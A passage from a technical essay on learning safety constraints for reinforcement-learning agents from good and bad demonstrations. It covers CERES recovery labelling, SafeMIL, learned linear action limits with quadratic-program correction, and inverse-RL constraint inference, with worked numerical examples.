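The 2018 paper by Pham and colleagues offers a way to find the decisive action. Their algorithm, CERES (Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping), has no antagonist. A direct agent tries to complete the task, and a recovery agent tries to avoid failure from states the direct agent has reached. The bad demonstrations come from agents that were trying to succeed or survive. Pham and colleagues released code for this method in a repository that its owner archived in July 2024.

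The labelling works as follows:

1. The direct agent attempts the task, and CERES records each state and the action executed there.
2. If the run ended in failure, CERES labels the last action as bad. It labels an action as good if the run continued for more than $n_s$ steps afterwards, where $n_s$ is a number the engineer chooses to suit the dynamics of the task. The remaining actions are uncertain.
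3. The recovery agent starts from the state that followed an uncertain action and tries to survive for $n_s$ steps.
4. If it survives, CERES labels the action as good, along with every earlier action in the run. If it fails in a set number of attempts, $n_a$, CERES labels the action as bad, along with every later one.

One test can label several actions because each state in a run leads to the next. If an agent can recover after the sixth action, it could also have recovered after the fifth, by taking the sixth action and then recovering from there. By the same reasoning, if it cannot recover after the seventh action, it cannot recover after the eighth. The labels in a failing run therefore change from good to bad only once, and the algorithm can find that point by repeatedly testing the middle of the uncertain actions. Each test settles about half of them, so 63 actions need six tests instead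 of as many as 63.

In the braking example, suppose that $n_s = 5$. The first three actions are good because the car went on for more than five steps after each of them, and the ninth is bad because it ended in the crash. Actions four to eight are uncertain. CERES could first test the sixth. A competent recovery agent can still brake and stop after that action, so actions four, five and six are good. CERES could then test the seventh. Braking after that action can't prevent the crash, so actions seven and eight are bad. CERES has then labelled the whole run correctly with two tests, although the second may take several attempts.

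The recovery agent gets +1 for each step it survives and $-n_s$ if it fails. With $n_s = 5$ and no discounting, surviving all five steps earns 5, while failing on the fifth earns 4 − 5 = −1. The total reward is therefore negative after any failure and positive after any success. The reward has no term for the target because the recovery agent only has to show that failure was avoidable.

If $n_s$ were 1 in the braking example, CERES would label the seventh action as good without a test, because the car survived more than one step afterwards. A larger value catches actions that take longer to cause a failure, but it leaves more actions uncertain and makes each test longer. It can also create new errors if a weak recovery agent avoids the original danger and then runs into another.

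One successful attempt shows that survival for $n_s$ steps was possible, but repeated failure may mean either that recovery was impossible or only that the recovery agent was not good enough. Suppose recovery is possible and the agent manages it in 30% of independent attempts. In $n_a = 5$ attempts, it will fail every time with probability $0.7^5$, or about 17%, and CERES will label a good action as bad. With ten attempts, the probability falls to about 3%.

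Such mistakes are most likely early in training, when the recovery agent has had little practice. They also spread to later actions in the same run. The published pseudocode adds labelled pairs to a buffer and has no step for rechecking old labels as the recovery agent improves. Pham and colleagues call the approach heuristic and say it may often be intractable to determine the status of an uncertain action beyond doubt.

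Correct labels can also mislead. Once the car is travelling at 7 m/s with 10 m left, every action is bad by the paper's definition, including full braking. But the car hits the wall at 3 m/s if it brakes fully and at more than 8 m/s if it keeps accelerating. A good-or-bad label cannot represent this difference, so the agent cannot learn from it to prefer the milder crash.

CERES also requires an environment that reports whether a run ended in success, failure or a timeout, because the last action is good after a success, bad after a failure and uncertain after a timeout. The environment must also be able to return to chosen states. If it has no function for this, Pham and colleagues suggest that an engineer with fine control over the environment could replay the recorded actions up to the chosen state. This works only if the same actions reliably lead to the same states.

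An antagonist could supply many runs that end in failure, and a recovery agent could then find the point in each run after which failure was unavoidable. The 2018 paper did not test this combination, and the abstract of the antagonist application does not mention a recovery agent.

### Learning from labels on whole runs

A run can't be restarted when the data consists of old recordings, such as logs of real traffic accidents. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) proposes a method for this case that uses a small set of trajectories labelled as non-preferred and a larger unlabelled set that mixes safe and unsafe ones. Nobody has to mark which individual actions were dangerous, and the learner never acts in the environment.

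SafeMIL adapts multiple instance learning, in which a learner sees labels on groups of examples, called bags, but not on the examples themselves. Each bag contains $K$ trajectories, drawn either from the non-preferred set or from the unlabelled set. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled trajectories are safe, the probability that an unlabelled bag contains at least one safe trajectory is $1 - (1-\alpha)^K$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this is about 57% for a bag of 8 and 99.9% for a bag of 64.

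SafeMIL trains a neural network $\hat c_\theta(s,a)$ that gives each state-action pair a cost between 0 and 1. The score of a bag $B$ is the average discounted cost of its trajectories:

$$\text{Score}(B) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{\tau \in B} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \hat c_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

A non-preferred bag $B_n$ should have a higher score than an unlabelled bag $B_u$, since the unlabelled bag probably contains some safe behaviour. This reasoning assumes that the non-preferred trajectories all have similar true costs. SafeMIL adjusts the network to minimise the average over many pairs of bags of

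$$-\ln \frac{e^{\text{Score}(B_n)}}{e^{\text{Score}(B_n)} + e^{\text{Score}(B_u)}}$$

If the two scores are equal, the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the non-preferred bag scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to about 0.13.

This loss can be used to identify individual actions even though the labels cover whole trajectories. Raising the cost of a state-action pair raises the score of every bag that contains it. If the pair is equally common in both kinds of bag, the effects on the loss cancel on average, so giving the pair a high cost doesn't reduce the loss. Pulling away from rest would be such a pair, since safe drivers also do it. Accelerating from 6 to 7 m/s with 16.5 m left before a wall would be rare among safe drivers, so its cost should rise.

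The learner then uses these costs for a weighted form of behavioural cloning. It copies the unlabelled trajectories, but gives each one the weight

$$w(\tau) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\beta} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \hat c_\theta(s_t, a_t)\right)$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly cost matters. With $\beta = 1$, a trajectory with a total cost of 1 gets about 20 times as much weight as one with a total cost of 4. The non-preferred trajectories thus affect the policy only through the costs, and the learner never copies them directly.

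To save computation, SafeMIL trains the cost network on short segments instead of whole trajectories, which brings back the labelling problem. The antagonist's nine-action run contains seven segments of three consecutive actions, and four of them contain no bad action. Burnwal and colleagues accept these errors, arguing that a bag with enough segments from non-preferred trajectories will still have a higher average cost than an unlabelled one. SafeMIL therefore relies on the errors averaging out, whereas CERES would try to correct the label on each harmless action.

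SafeMIL's costs reflect what tends to appear in unsafe runs, which may differ from what makes them unsafe. The difference matters if an antagonist produces the unsafe runs. Burnwal and colleagues define a non-preferred trajectory as one that achieves a high return but violates a safety constraint, like a driver who arrives quickly by running red lights. Apart from the violations, such a driver behaves much like a safe one. An antagonist may never head for the destination, so the network could identify the antagonist's runs by their direction of travel and assign high costs to harmless detours.

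An engineer could reduce this problem by training the antagonist to make normal progress and violate the constraint along the way. But anyone who can train an antagonist in a simulator can usually also restart the simulator, so a recovery test looks like the better way to label the antagonist's runs. It checks whether the agent could still have avoided failure, regardless of where it was heading.

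## How do good and bad demonstrations together set limits on actions?

In their 2022 patent, US 11,501,157, Pham and colleagues use good and bad demonstrations to train a network that limits which actions an agent may take in each state. The agent then uses RL to search for the best policy within those limits. The patent's term for this is action shaping. The antagonist application has the same term in its title, so setting such limits is the obvious use for an antagonist's recordings. IBM filed the patent in July 2018. It contains no experiments, but the group's 2018 paper tests the method on the maze and on a harder variant of it.

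### Limits as straight lines

Write the agent's step in the maze as a vector $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ is the move to the right and $x_2$ the move upwards. An action constraint is a condition that a step must satisfy before the agent may take it. The simplest kind is linear, such as $x_1 \le 0.05$, which permits every step on one side of a straight line and forbids every step on the other. Several linear constraints together take the form

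$$\mathbf{G}_s \mathbf{x} \le \mathbf{h}_s$$

Each row of the matrix $\mathbf{G}_s$ sets the direction of one line, and the matching entry of $\mathbf{h}_s$ sets how far out that line lies. A neural network, called the constraint network, takes the state $s$ as input and outputs both $\mathbf{G}_s$ and $\mathbf{h}_s$. The network should output a tight limit on steps to the right when the agent is just to the left of a wall, and a loose limit when the agent is in open space.

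The network learns from the rule that a good action must satisfy every constraint and a bad action must violate at least one. One violation is enough because a step can hit the wall on the right without also going too far upwards.

To turn this rule into a loss, Pham and colleagues measure how far an action lies from each limit. For constraint $i$, with row $\mathbf{g}_i$ and entry $h_i$, let $c_i = \mathbf{g}_i \mathbf{x} - h_i$. This number is positive if the constraint forbids the action and zero or negative if it permits it. The violation margin $M_i^V = \max(0, c_i)$ is the distance by which the action exceeds the limit, and the satisfaction margin $M_i^S = \max(0, -c_i)$ is the distance by which it stays inside. The loss for one demonstration is

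$$\mathcal{L}(s, \mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} \max_i M_i^V & \text{if the action is good} \\ \min_i M_i^S & \text{if the action is bad} \end{cases}$$

A good action has zero loss only when its worst violation is zero, so it must be inside all the limits. A bad action has zero loss if any one of its satisfaction margins is zero.

Suppose that in some state the network currently outputs the limits $x_1 \le 0.05$ and $x_2 \le 0.08$. Three demonstrations from that state would then have these losses:

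| Action | Label | Position relative to $x_1 \le 0.05$ | Position relative to $x_2 \le 0.08$ | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.02, 0.03) | Good | 0.03 inside | 0.05 inside | 0 |
| (0.09, 0.01) | Bad | 0.04 outside | 0.07 inside | 0 |
| (0.04, 0.01) | Bad | 0.01 inside | 0.07 inside | 0.01 |

Only the last action produces a loss. The loss is the smaller of the two margins by which it satisfies the limits, here the margin for the first limit, so training changes only that limit. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.04 brings the loss to zero, and the good action still satisfies both limits.

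Now remove the two bad actions. The good action has zero loss with the first limit at 0.05, and it would also have zero loss with the limit at 0.1 or anywhere further out. A good action at (0.07, 0.03) would have a loss of 0.02 and would push the limit outwards. Good actions therefore loosen a limit or have no effect on it. (The network can also turn a line to let a good action in, which may shut out other actions by accident, but no good action's loss ever falls because the network shut something else out.)

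Actions labeled as bad only tighten the limits. In places where only an antagonist goes, no good labels would offset its bad ones, so the limits could become much too strict. If the antagonist's recordings label a harmless action as bad in a place where competent agents also go, the network would learn a compromise between that label and the good labels on similar actions.

### Keeping the limits meaningful

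As it stands, the loss has a useless solution. If the network outputs only zeros, every constraint becomes $0 \le 0$, which permits every action. All the margins are then zero, so the loss is zero for both good and bad actions.

Scaling a constraint causes a milder version of the same problem. The constraints $x_1 \le 0.05$ and $0.1x_1 \le 0.005$ permit the same steps, but the margins of the second are a tenth as large, so the network could cut the loss of the bad action (0.04, 0.01) from 0.01 to 0.001 without moving the limit.

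Pham and colleagues prevent both by fixing the length of each row of $\mathbf{G}_s$ at 1, so that $c_i$ is always a true distance. Their network outputs an angle $\phi$ for each constraint, and the row is $(\cos\phi, \sin\phi)$, which has length 1 for any angle. The limit $x_1 \le 0.05$ has an angle of 0 degrees, and $x_2 \le 0.08$ has an angle of 90 degrees. They use angles because they found that if the network outputs an arbitrary row, which is then divided by its length, the outputs can grow indefinitely, or shrink until the division causes numerical errors.

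The network could also output limits that no action satisfies, such as $x_1 \le 1$ together with $x_1 \ge 2$. The demonstrations don't necessarily prevent this, because a few isolated examples can't separate safe from unsafe actions cleanly in every state. The remedy is an interior point $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, an action that the limits always permit. The network computes

$$\mathbf{h}_s = \mathbf{G}_s \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{h}_+$$

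where every entry of $\mathbf{h}_+$ is positive, so each limit lies some distance beyond the interior point. In the maze, that distance is between 0.01 and 0.1. If the interior point is standing still, a limit 0.1 away excludes nothing, because the agent can't step any further than that. A limit 0.01 away still leaves it some room to explore.

The interior point guarantees that the agent always has an allowed action, but that action may be unsafe. Standing still is safe when the agent controls its position directly, but if it controls forces, applying no force can let it coast into a wall. Pham and colleagues recognise that a fallback of zero may be unsafe and suggest that the network could learn the interior point, but in some states no safe choice exists. In the earlier braking example, every action is bad once the car is travelling at 7 m/s with 10 m left. The network can't forbid all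 of them, and the loss doesn't ensure that full braking is the one it allows.

### Correcting a proposed action

During RL, the policy proposes an action $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ without regard to the limits. A solver then finds the closest action that satisfies them:

$$\mathbf{x}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{x}} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \tilde{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{G}_s \mathbf{x} \le \mathbf{h}_s$$

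This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. With the limits $x_1 \le 0.05$ and $x_2 \le 0.08$, the proposal (0.09, 0.01) becomes (0.05, 0.01). The agent moves less to the right but keeps its upward movement, so a diagonal step towards a wall tends to become a step along it. A proposal that already satisfies the limits stays the same.

In this example, the loss can also reach zero before the rule is satisfied. Suppose training has lowered the first limit to 0.04 in response to the bad action (0.04, 0.01). That action now lies exactly on the limit, so its loss is zero, but the limit still permits it. The solver would then correct (0.09, 0.01) to (0.04, 0.01), which is the bad action itself. Requiring bad actions to lie slightly outside the limit could fix this.

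*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) had already used this correction with manually specified limits. The paper was motivated by the difficulty of choosing a collision penalty. A simulated two-joint arm never learned to avoid an obstacle when the penalty was 20, and it stayed near its starting position when the penalty was 1,000. The arm earned similar rewards with penalties of 100 and 200, but it collided half as often with the higher one.

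With a correction step, the RL algorithm can learn from the action the policy proposed, from the one the robot carried out, or from both. Pham and colleagues compared these options over 7,000 training runs on a simulated industrial arm with six joints:

| What the policy learned from | Runs to reach an average reward of 700 | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own actions, with no correction | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |
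| Proposed actions | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
| Corrected actions | Never | – |
| Both | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |

None of the corrected versions collided, whereas the uncorrected one learned to reach the target without properly learning to avoid the obstacle. Learning from corrected actions alone probably failed because those actions were too far from the policy's own choices. The version that learned from both proposed and corrected actions used each proposal first, with a penalty for the size of its violation, and then the correction, with the full reward. Solving the quadratic program added only about 4 milliseconds to a 60-millisecond step.

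The group then tried the policies on a real arm. The policy trained without correction reached a target behind a balloon but knocked the balloon down, while the policy trained with correction avoided the balloon. In another test, the real arm learned a simpler task from scratch next to a cake and did not touch the cake in six hours of training.

These results depended on people working out 36 constraints on the positions, speeds and torques of the joints, and 20 on collisions. The software could read many of the joint limits from the manufacturer's files, but the group had to build a simplified shape for each part of the arm by hand. They listed the difficulty of formalising safety constraints as a limitation of the method, which the 2018 work addresses by learning $\mathbf{G}_s$ and $\mathbf{h}_s$ from demonstrations.

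The 2018 method trains the policy on its proposals, with no penalty for constraint violations. The proposals (0.09, 0.01) and (0.05, 0.01) lead to the same executed step and reward, so training does not favour the safe one. The policy may keep proposing steps into walls indefinitely, so removing the constraint network after training could be dangerous.

A learner that computes its updates by differentiating through the correction has a related problem. If the first component of the proposal changes from 0.09 to 0.08, the corrected action stays the same, so the gradient in that direction is zero and the learner gets no signal from it. Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025) identify these zero gradients and the solver's extra running time as weaknesses of methods that correct actions this way.

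Commercial software can now correct an agent's action to the nearest permitted one. MathWorks' *Train Reinforcement Learning Agent with Constraint Enforcement* demonstrates this on a ball that must stay between 0 and 1 on a line. The training data comes from random actions, and a run ends when the ball leaves that range. Random actions easily cause failures in such a small environment, so an antagonist is hardly needed for this kind of task.

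### Results in the maze

For the position-controlled maze, Pham and colleagues trained the constraint network on the 7,228 good and 15,994 bad pairs from the human-guided runs. The network produced two constraints per state. Each training batch contained 32 good and 32 bad pairs, so one pass through the bad pairs used each good pair about 2.2 times.

After each pass, they counted how many good pairs satisfied the limits and how many bad pairs violated them. The share of correctly separated pairs rose as the loss fell, which supports using the loss as a stand-in for the original rule. But they don't describe a test on pairs that the network had not trained on, so the count gives little evidence about unfamiliar states.

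Pham and colleagues then held the constraint network fixed and trained a policy with RL, once with the learned limits and once without. The policy with limits started and finished with a higher reward. They attribute the better start to avoiding collisions.

Another possible explanation for the gain in reward is that the network learned to keep the agent moving towards the target. It may have learned this from the bad pairs that were the person's own steps reversed, since the state includes the target's position. An agent limited in this way would get more reward even if it collided just as often. The 2022 patent supports this explanation because it describes action shaping mainly as a way to speed up learning, and its claims require restricted actions to reach the goal faster than unrestricted ones. Training a second network without the reversed steps, and counting collisions separately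 from reward, would show how much of the gain came from fewer collisions.

The reversed steps may also use up part of the network's capacity. If one of the two limits rules out going back, only one is left for the walls, but an agent in a corner has two walls to avoid.

The experiment shows that limits learned from good and bad demonstrations together can help an RL agent. It doesn't show whether they produce a safer agent than behavioural cloning, because the comparison omits a clone trained on the same good pairs.

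### Obstacles in new places

In the second, harder experiment, the holes moved to new random positions at the start of each run and then stayed still. CERES collected all its own demonstrations, using the recovery agent to label uncertain actions, and trained the constraint network alongside the policy. The state now also included the agent's velocity and its distance to the nearest obstacle along eight evenly spaced beams, similar to laser scanner readings.

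The task had four variants. The agent controlled either its position or the forces acting on it, and the policy received either the full state or only information about the agent and the target. The constraint network always received the full state. Pham and colleagues compared CERES with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), using the same settings and random seeds for both. PPO is a widely used RL algorithm that CERES also uses to train its agents.

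CERES did best when the policy received less information. The full-observation results were weak, and Pham and colleagues comment that those tasks seem difficult to begin with. They suggest that with fewer inputs the policy can handle general navigation while the constraint network handles distances. The paper plots the rewards but does not state final values or collision rates, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

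The comparison on reduced observations also favours CERES. Plain PPO had no information about where the holes were, and they were in new places each time, so it could not have learned to avoid them reliably. The CERES policy lacked this information too, but the constraint network corrected its steps using the eight distances. At least part of the advantage must come from this extra information. It would be more informative to compare CERES with reduced observations to PPO with full ones, since the two systems would then have the same information overall.

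CERES also takes more steps in the environment per round of training, because the recovery agent has to train too. Like the maze experiment, this one included neither a cloned policy nor an antagonist.

CERES does not keep the agent safe while it learns, either. The agent has to fail so that CERES can collect bad demonstrations, and the first limits are based on very few of them. Pham and colleagues found it useful to apply the correction only some of the time, with a probability equal to the share of labelled actions that the limits classified correctly. If that share were 80%, one proposed action in five would go uncorrected. Uncorrected actions are acceptable in a simulator but not for the arm next to the cake.

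Leaving some steps uncorrected can expose limits that wrongly forbid a safe action. CERES labels the action the agent carried out, not the one it proposed, so if every forbidden proposal were corrected, the agent would never take that safe action and CERES could never label it as good. The chance of exposing such mistakes shrinks as the limits get better at separating the actions already labelled.

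### Safe actions on both sides of an obstacle

Linear limits always leave a convex region, so if they permit two actions, they also permit every action on the straight line between them. This suits an agent beside a straight wall, but not one facing a narrow obstacle that it could pass on either side.

Suppose full steps of 0.1 are safe at 30 degrees to the left and 30 degrees to the right, but a step of 0.07 straight ahead hits the obstacle. Standing still is the interior point. The bad step lies inside the triangle formed by standing still and the two good steps, so any limits that permit those three also permit the bad step. The network therefore has to get at least one of the labels wrong.

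Which example the network gets wrong depends on how the examples are weighted. If each counts once, the network reaches the lowest possible total loss, about 0.017, by permitting the collision as well as both good steps. Closing off one of the two routes would forbid the collision but raise the loss to about 0.032. If the bad example counts twice, permitting the collision gives a loss of about 0.033, slightly more than closing off a route. The mixture of good and bad examples therefore affects safety directly. Pham and colleagues mention weighting the two parts of the loss differently as an alternative to balanced batches, and an engineer who cares more about avoiding collisions than detours would want to weight the bad examples more heavily.

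Adding more linear constraints would not help, because the permitted region would still be convex. The network could use curved constraints or several separate regions, but finding the nearest permitted action would then be harder than solving a quadratic program.

Even where the safe actions form a convex region, the solver guarantees only that the executed action satisfies the limits. With OptLayer, that action is safe if the engineers' equations are correct and the sensors are accurate. With a learned network, safety also requires the limits to be correct in states unlike any in the training data. In those states, the limits depend on how the network generalises, just as a clone's actions do.

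An engineer could combine hand-written and learned limits in one matrix, since they have the same form. The hand-written rows would cover well-understood dangers, such as exceeding a joint's maximum torque, and the learned rows would cover the rest. The interior point would then have to satisfy the hand-written rows too, or the two sets of limits might leave the agent with no permitted action.

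## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer what to avoid?

The constraint network learns from labelled failures what to forbid. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can sometimes reach similar conclusions from good demonstrations alone, by inferring what reward the expert was pursuing. If the expert passes up an easy route, for example, they may have had a reason to avoid it.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

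The zero reward fits any demonstration, but good demonstrations can also fit different nonzero rewards equally well. In the maze, a collision ends the run and the agent loses its bonus for reaching the target, so the best routes are the same whether the penalty for hitting a wall is 0, 10 or 200 points. Perfect demonstrations therefore can't show how bad a collision is. A clumsier learner needs to know this, because it should keep further from walls when the penalty is large.

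Many rewards can make the same policy optimal, and Ng and Russell characterised the full set in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. An IRL method therefore has to add an assumption to choose among the candidates, and this assumption affects what it infers about actions the expert never took.

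### The maximum-entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert usually, but not always, takes routes with a high reward. They describe each route $\zeta$ by its feature counts $f_\zeta$, such as the number of steps, and give each feature a weight in $\theta$. If actions have predictable results, the probability of a route is

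$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}$ over all possible routes. Each extra point of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. The name comes from the principle behind the formula: among all distributions that match the expert's average feature counts, it is the one with no further preferences.

Learning adjusts $\theta$ to make the demonstrations more likely. The gradient of their average log-likelihood is

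$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta) f_\zeta$$

The first term is the expert's average feature counts, and the second is the counts the model expects.

Suppose an expert has only two routes, a four-step shortcut through a gap and a six-step route that avoids it, and takes the longer one. The features are the number of steps and the number of passes through the gap. If the initial weights are −1 per step and 0 for the gap, the model gives the shortcut a probability of $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{-6})$, or about 0.88. The expected counts are then 4.24 steps and 0.88 passes, whereas the expert took six steps and made no passes. Subtracting the expected counts from the expert's gives a gradient of +1.76 for steps and −0.88 for the gap.

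The −0.88 comes entirely from the second term, which acts as an implicit negative example. The model predicted a pass through the gap that the expert didn't make, so the reward for that pass goes down, even though nobody recorded one or labelled it as bad. Behavioural cloning also lowers the probability of actions the expert didn't take, but only in the states it was trained on. Inverse reinforcement learning attaches the penalty to a feature, so it carries over to similar gaps elsewhere.

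The step weight of +1.76 reflects the same ambiguity, since the expert may like walking. If an engineer already knows that each step has a reward of −1, only the gap's weight can change. That weight then keeps falling without limit, because the model always gives the shortcut some probability, and in the limit the gap is forbidden.

### From a detour to a prohibition

Once the penalty for each step is known, the model also gives how strongly a detour suggests a prohibition. If the gap is open, the expert takes the six-step route with a probability of about 0.12. If the gap is forbidden, the expert must take it. A detour is therefore 8.4 times as likely if the gap is forbidden as if it is open. An initial 1% probability of a prohibition rises to about 8% after one detour, 42% after two and 86% after three. This assumes the detours are independent, which they may not be if the expert is following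 a habit.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, draw a firmer conclusion. If a demonstration is safe and optimal, every cheaper route that respects the known constraints must be unsafe. Their method works as follows:

1. For each demonstration, it samples cheaper routes between the same start and end points that the agent could physically follow.
2. It divides the space into cells, each of which is either safe or unsafe.
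3. It searches for an assignment in which every cell on a demonstrated route is safe and every cheaper route contains at least one unsafe cell.

The shorter routes are in effect bad demonstrations that the computer generates itself. It labels them unsafe because the expert didn't take them, so no simulator has to report a failure. But a label on a whole route again doesn't show which part was dangerous. If the four-step route crosses three cells between its ends, there are seven possible combinations of unsafe cells. If other demonstrations crossed two of the cells safely, the third must be unsafe. Chou and colleagues also sample changes to short stretches of a demonstrated route, which leave fewer cells that could be unsafe.

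A grid of 25 cells has about 33.6 million possible sets of unsafe cells. Four demonstrations reduced these to 256, and adding the inferred unsafe routes reduced them to three. No further demonstrations could distinguish between the last three, because no higher-reward route passed through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) uses the maximum-entropy model to rank possible prohibitions. The algorithm starts with no prohibitions. In each round, it forbids the state, action or feature whose removal eliminates the routes with the greatest total probability, without ruling out any demonstration. Forbidding everything the expert didn't do would make the demonstrations most likely, so the algorithm stops when another prohibition would hardly improve the match between the predicted and demonstrated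 routes.

Adding a third route to the example shows the effect of this rule. The route takes ten steps and ends in a hole that is missing from the model, which gives the route a probability of only 0.2%. Scobee and Sastry measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability of the expert's route. It starts at 2.13, falls to 0.018 when the gap is forbidden, and would fall to zero if the ten-step route were forbidden as well. But this last gain is smaller than the threshold of 0.1 that they chose for their experiments, so the algorithm stops and the hole remains permitted.

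In their test on a nine-by-nine grid, the algorithm similarly failed to rule out one of the forbidden actions, a diagonal move up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom-right corner, so demonstrators would hardly ever have used that move anyway, and its absence from 100 demonstrations was unsurprising.

Another test of the algorithm used other researchers' recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The reward came from earlier recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, although the recordings contained no collisions. It also produced three false prohibitions and missed some of the obstacle's cells, but the prohibitions it found made the missed cells unlikely to be visited.

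### When the inference fails

An imperfect expert may take a detour by mistake. If the expert's route can cost up to 50% more than the best safe one, a six-step route doesn't show that a four-step route is unsafe. Chou and colleagues therefore used probabilities when they learned from people steering a simulated car. They treated a route as certainly unsafe if it cost less than 90% of the human's, and gradually lowered that probability to zero as the cost rose to match the human's. The errors were larger than in any of their other experiments.

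Assuming the wrong reward can also make a preference look like a prohibition. Ziebart and colleagues studied the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Only 43% of the test trips matched the predicted fastest route over at least 90% of the distance. Assuming that drivers care only about time would lead to the conclusion that many faster roads were forbidden, even though other taxis used them. Learning drivers' preferences among turns and types of road raised the share of matching trips to 53%. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so constraint-inference methods usually assume that the reward is known.

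Expert demonstrations don't reveal a danger if the expert had no incentive to risk it. For example, when a straight road runs beside a cliff, driving off the edge doesn't shorten the journey, so an expert would stay on the road even if the drop were harmless. An antagonist would find the cliff quickly if the simulator registers the fall.

Chou and colleagues show that their method can identify with certainty only the outer layer of an unsafe region, one step deep. Any route to the interior crosses this layer first, so the demonstrations can't show whether the interior is also unsafe. This is another limit of good demonstrations, but it is mostly harmless because an agent that stays out of the outer layer can't reach the interior.

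### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

Listing forbidden cells becomes impractical in large or continuous environments. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on Scobee and Sastry's approach with a method called ICRL, which trains a network to estimate the probability that each action is safe and multiplies these probabilities to judge a whole route. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, argue that this can make an agent too cautious. For example, a 50-step route with a probability of 0.95 at every step would score only 0.08.

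Their own algorithm, SafeQIL, assesses states one at a time and never writes down a set of constraints. It trains a discriminator to estimate the probability $d(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations and not from the learner's own runs. The learner's reward is then a mixture of the known task reward $r$ and a penalty for unfamiliar states:

$$R = d(s)\, r(s,a) + (1 - d(s)) \ln d(s)$$

With a task reward of 1, a state with $d(s) = 0.5$ gives about 0.15 and one with $d(s) = 0.01$ gives about −4.5. SafeQIL also discourages the learner from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than the most similar demonstrated one, so a learner that strays has an incentive to return to demonstrated states.

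Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks, with 40 human demonstrations for each. They compared it with VICRL, the method introduced in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and with SAC, a standard RL algorithm that ignores constraints. Each entry below gives the average safety cost, where lower is better, followed by the average task reward:

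| Task | Human | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a goal | 0 / 11.4 | 34.2 / 5.3 | 63.0 / 21.9 | 49.2 / 27.5 |
| Circling within boundaries | 0 / 24.3 | 29.3 / 27.1 | 5.5 / 26.3 | 392.2 / 58.8 |
| Pressing buttons | 0 / 14.1 | 70.1 / −3.8 | 34.7 / −14.1 | 299.3 / 19.5 |
| Pushing an object | 0 / 7.5 | 57.2 / −0.6 | 55.8 / −9.1 | 245.4 / 1.5 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than SAC on every task, but VICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three of the four. In the last two tasks, both methods made the agent safer largely by giving up task performance. The human demonstrators violated no constraints and still earned positive rewards, so the tasks could be done safely.

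A likely reason for the gap is that SafeQIL's penalty does not distinguish harmless unfamiliar states from dangerous ones. Bad demonstrations could help make that distinction. However, the results come from only three training runs per method, and SafeQIL's cost on the button task varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 73.

### Adding failures to IRL

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, extended a version of maximum-entropy IRL to use failed demonstrations as well as successful ones. Their reward is the sum of two parts, each with its own weights. One set of weights, $w^D$, moves the policy's feature counts towards those of the successful runs, as in ordinary IRL. The other set moves the policy away from the failed runs:

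$$w^F_k = \frac{\mu_k - \tilde\mu^F_k}{\lambda}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the learner's expected count of feature $k$ when it starts from the same states as the failed runs, $\tilde\mu^F_k$ is the average count in those runs, and $\lambda$ controls how much the failures matter. If the failed runs average 0.8 collisions, the learner averages 0.2, and $\lambda = 0.5$, the weight for collisions is −1.2. If the failed runs and the learner both reach the target 90% of the time, the weight for reaching it is zero, so the failures do not discourage the learner from completing the task. A run can therefore be useful even if only part of it was wrong. The algorithm starts with a large $\lambda$, which gives the failures almost no effect, and gradually lowers it.

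In the first experiments, a simulated robot had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. The failed demonstrations came from a policy designed to maximise a different reward, such as one for entering the obstacle's cell. This policy closely resembled an antagonist, although Shiarlis and colleagues computed it from a known model of the environment instead of training it by trial and error.

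Adding these failures improved the robot's score on the true task. It also reduced contact with the obstacle, which was measured separately, when the successful runs aimed only for the target. When the successful runs already showed the robot avoiding the obstacle, contact was about the same as with ordinary IRL. This suggests that bad demonstrations improve safety most when the good ones don't already show how to avoid the danger.

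Ordinary IRL learned a flat reward around the obstacle, while the version with failures learned a low reward for the obstacle and its surroundings. An agent trained on the second reward would therefore have a reason to avoid the obstacle even from a starting position that no demonstration covered. The version with failures also kept its advantage on the task when Shiarlis and colleagues increased the number of starting states for successful runs from 5 to 2,000 and kept the number for failed runs at 5.

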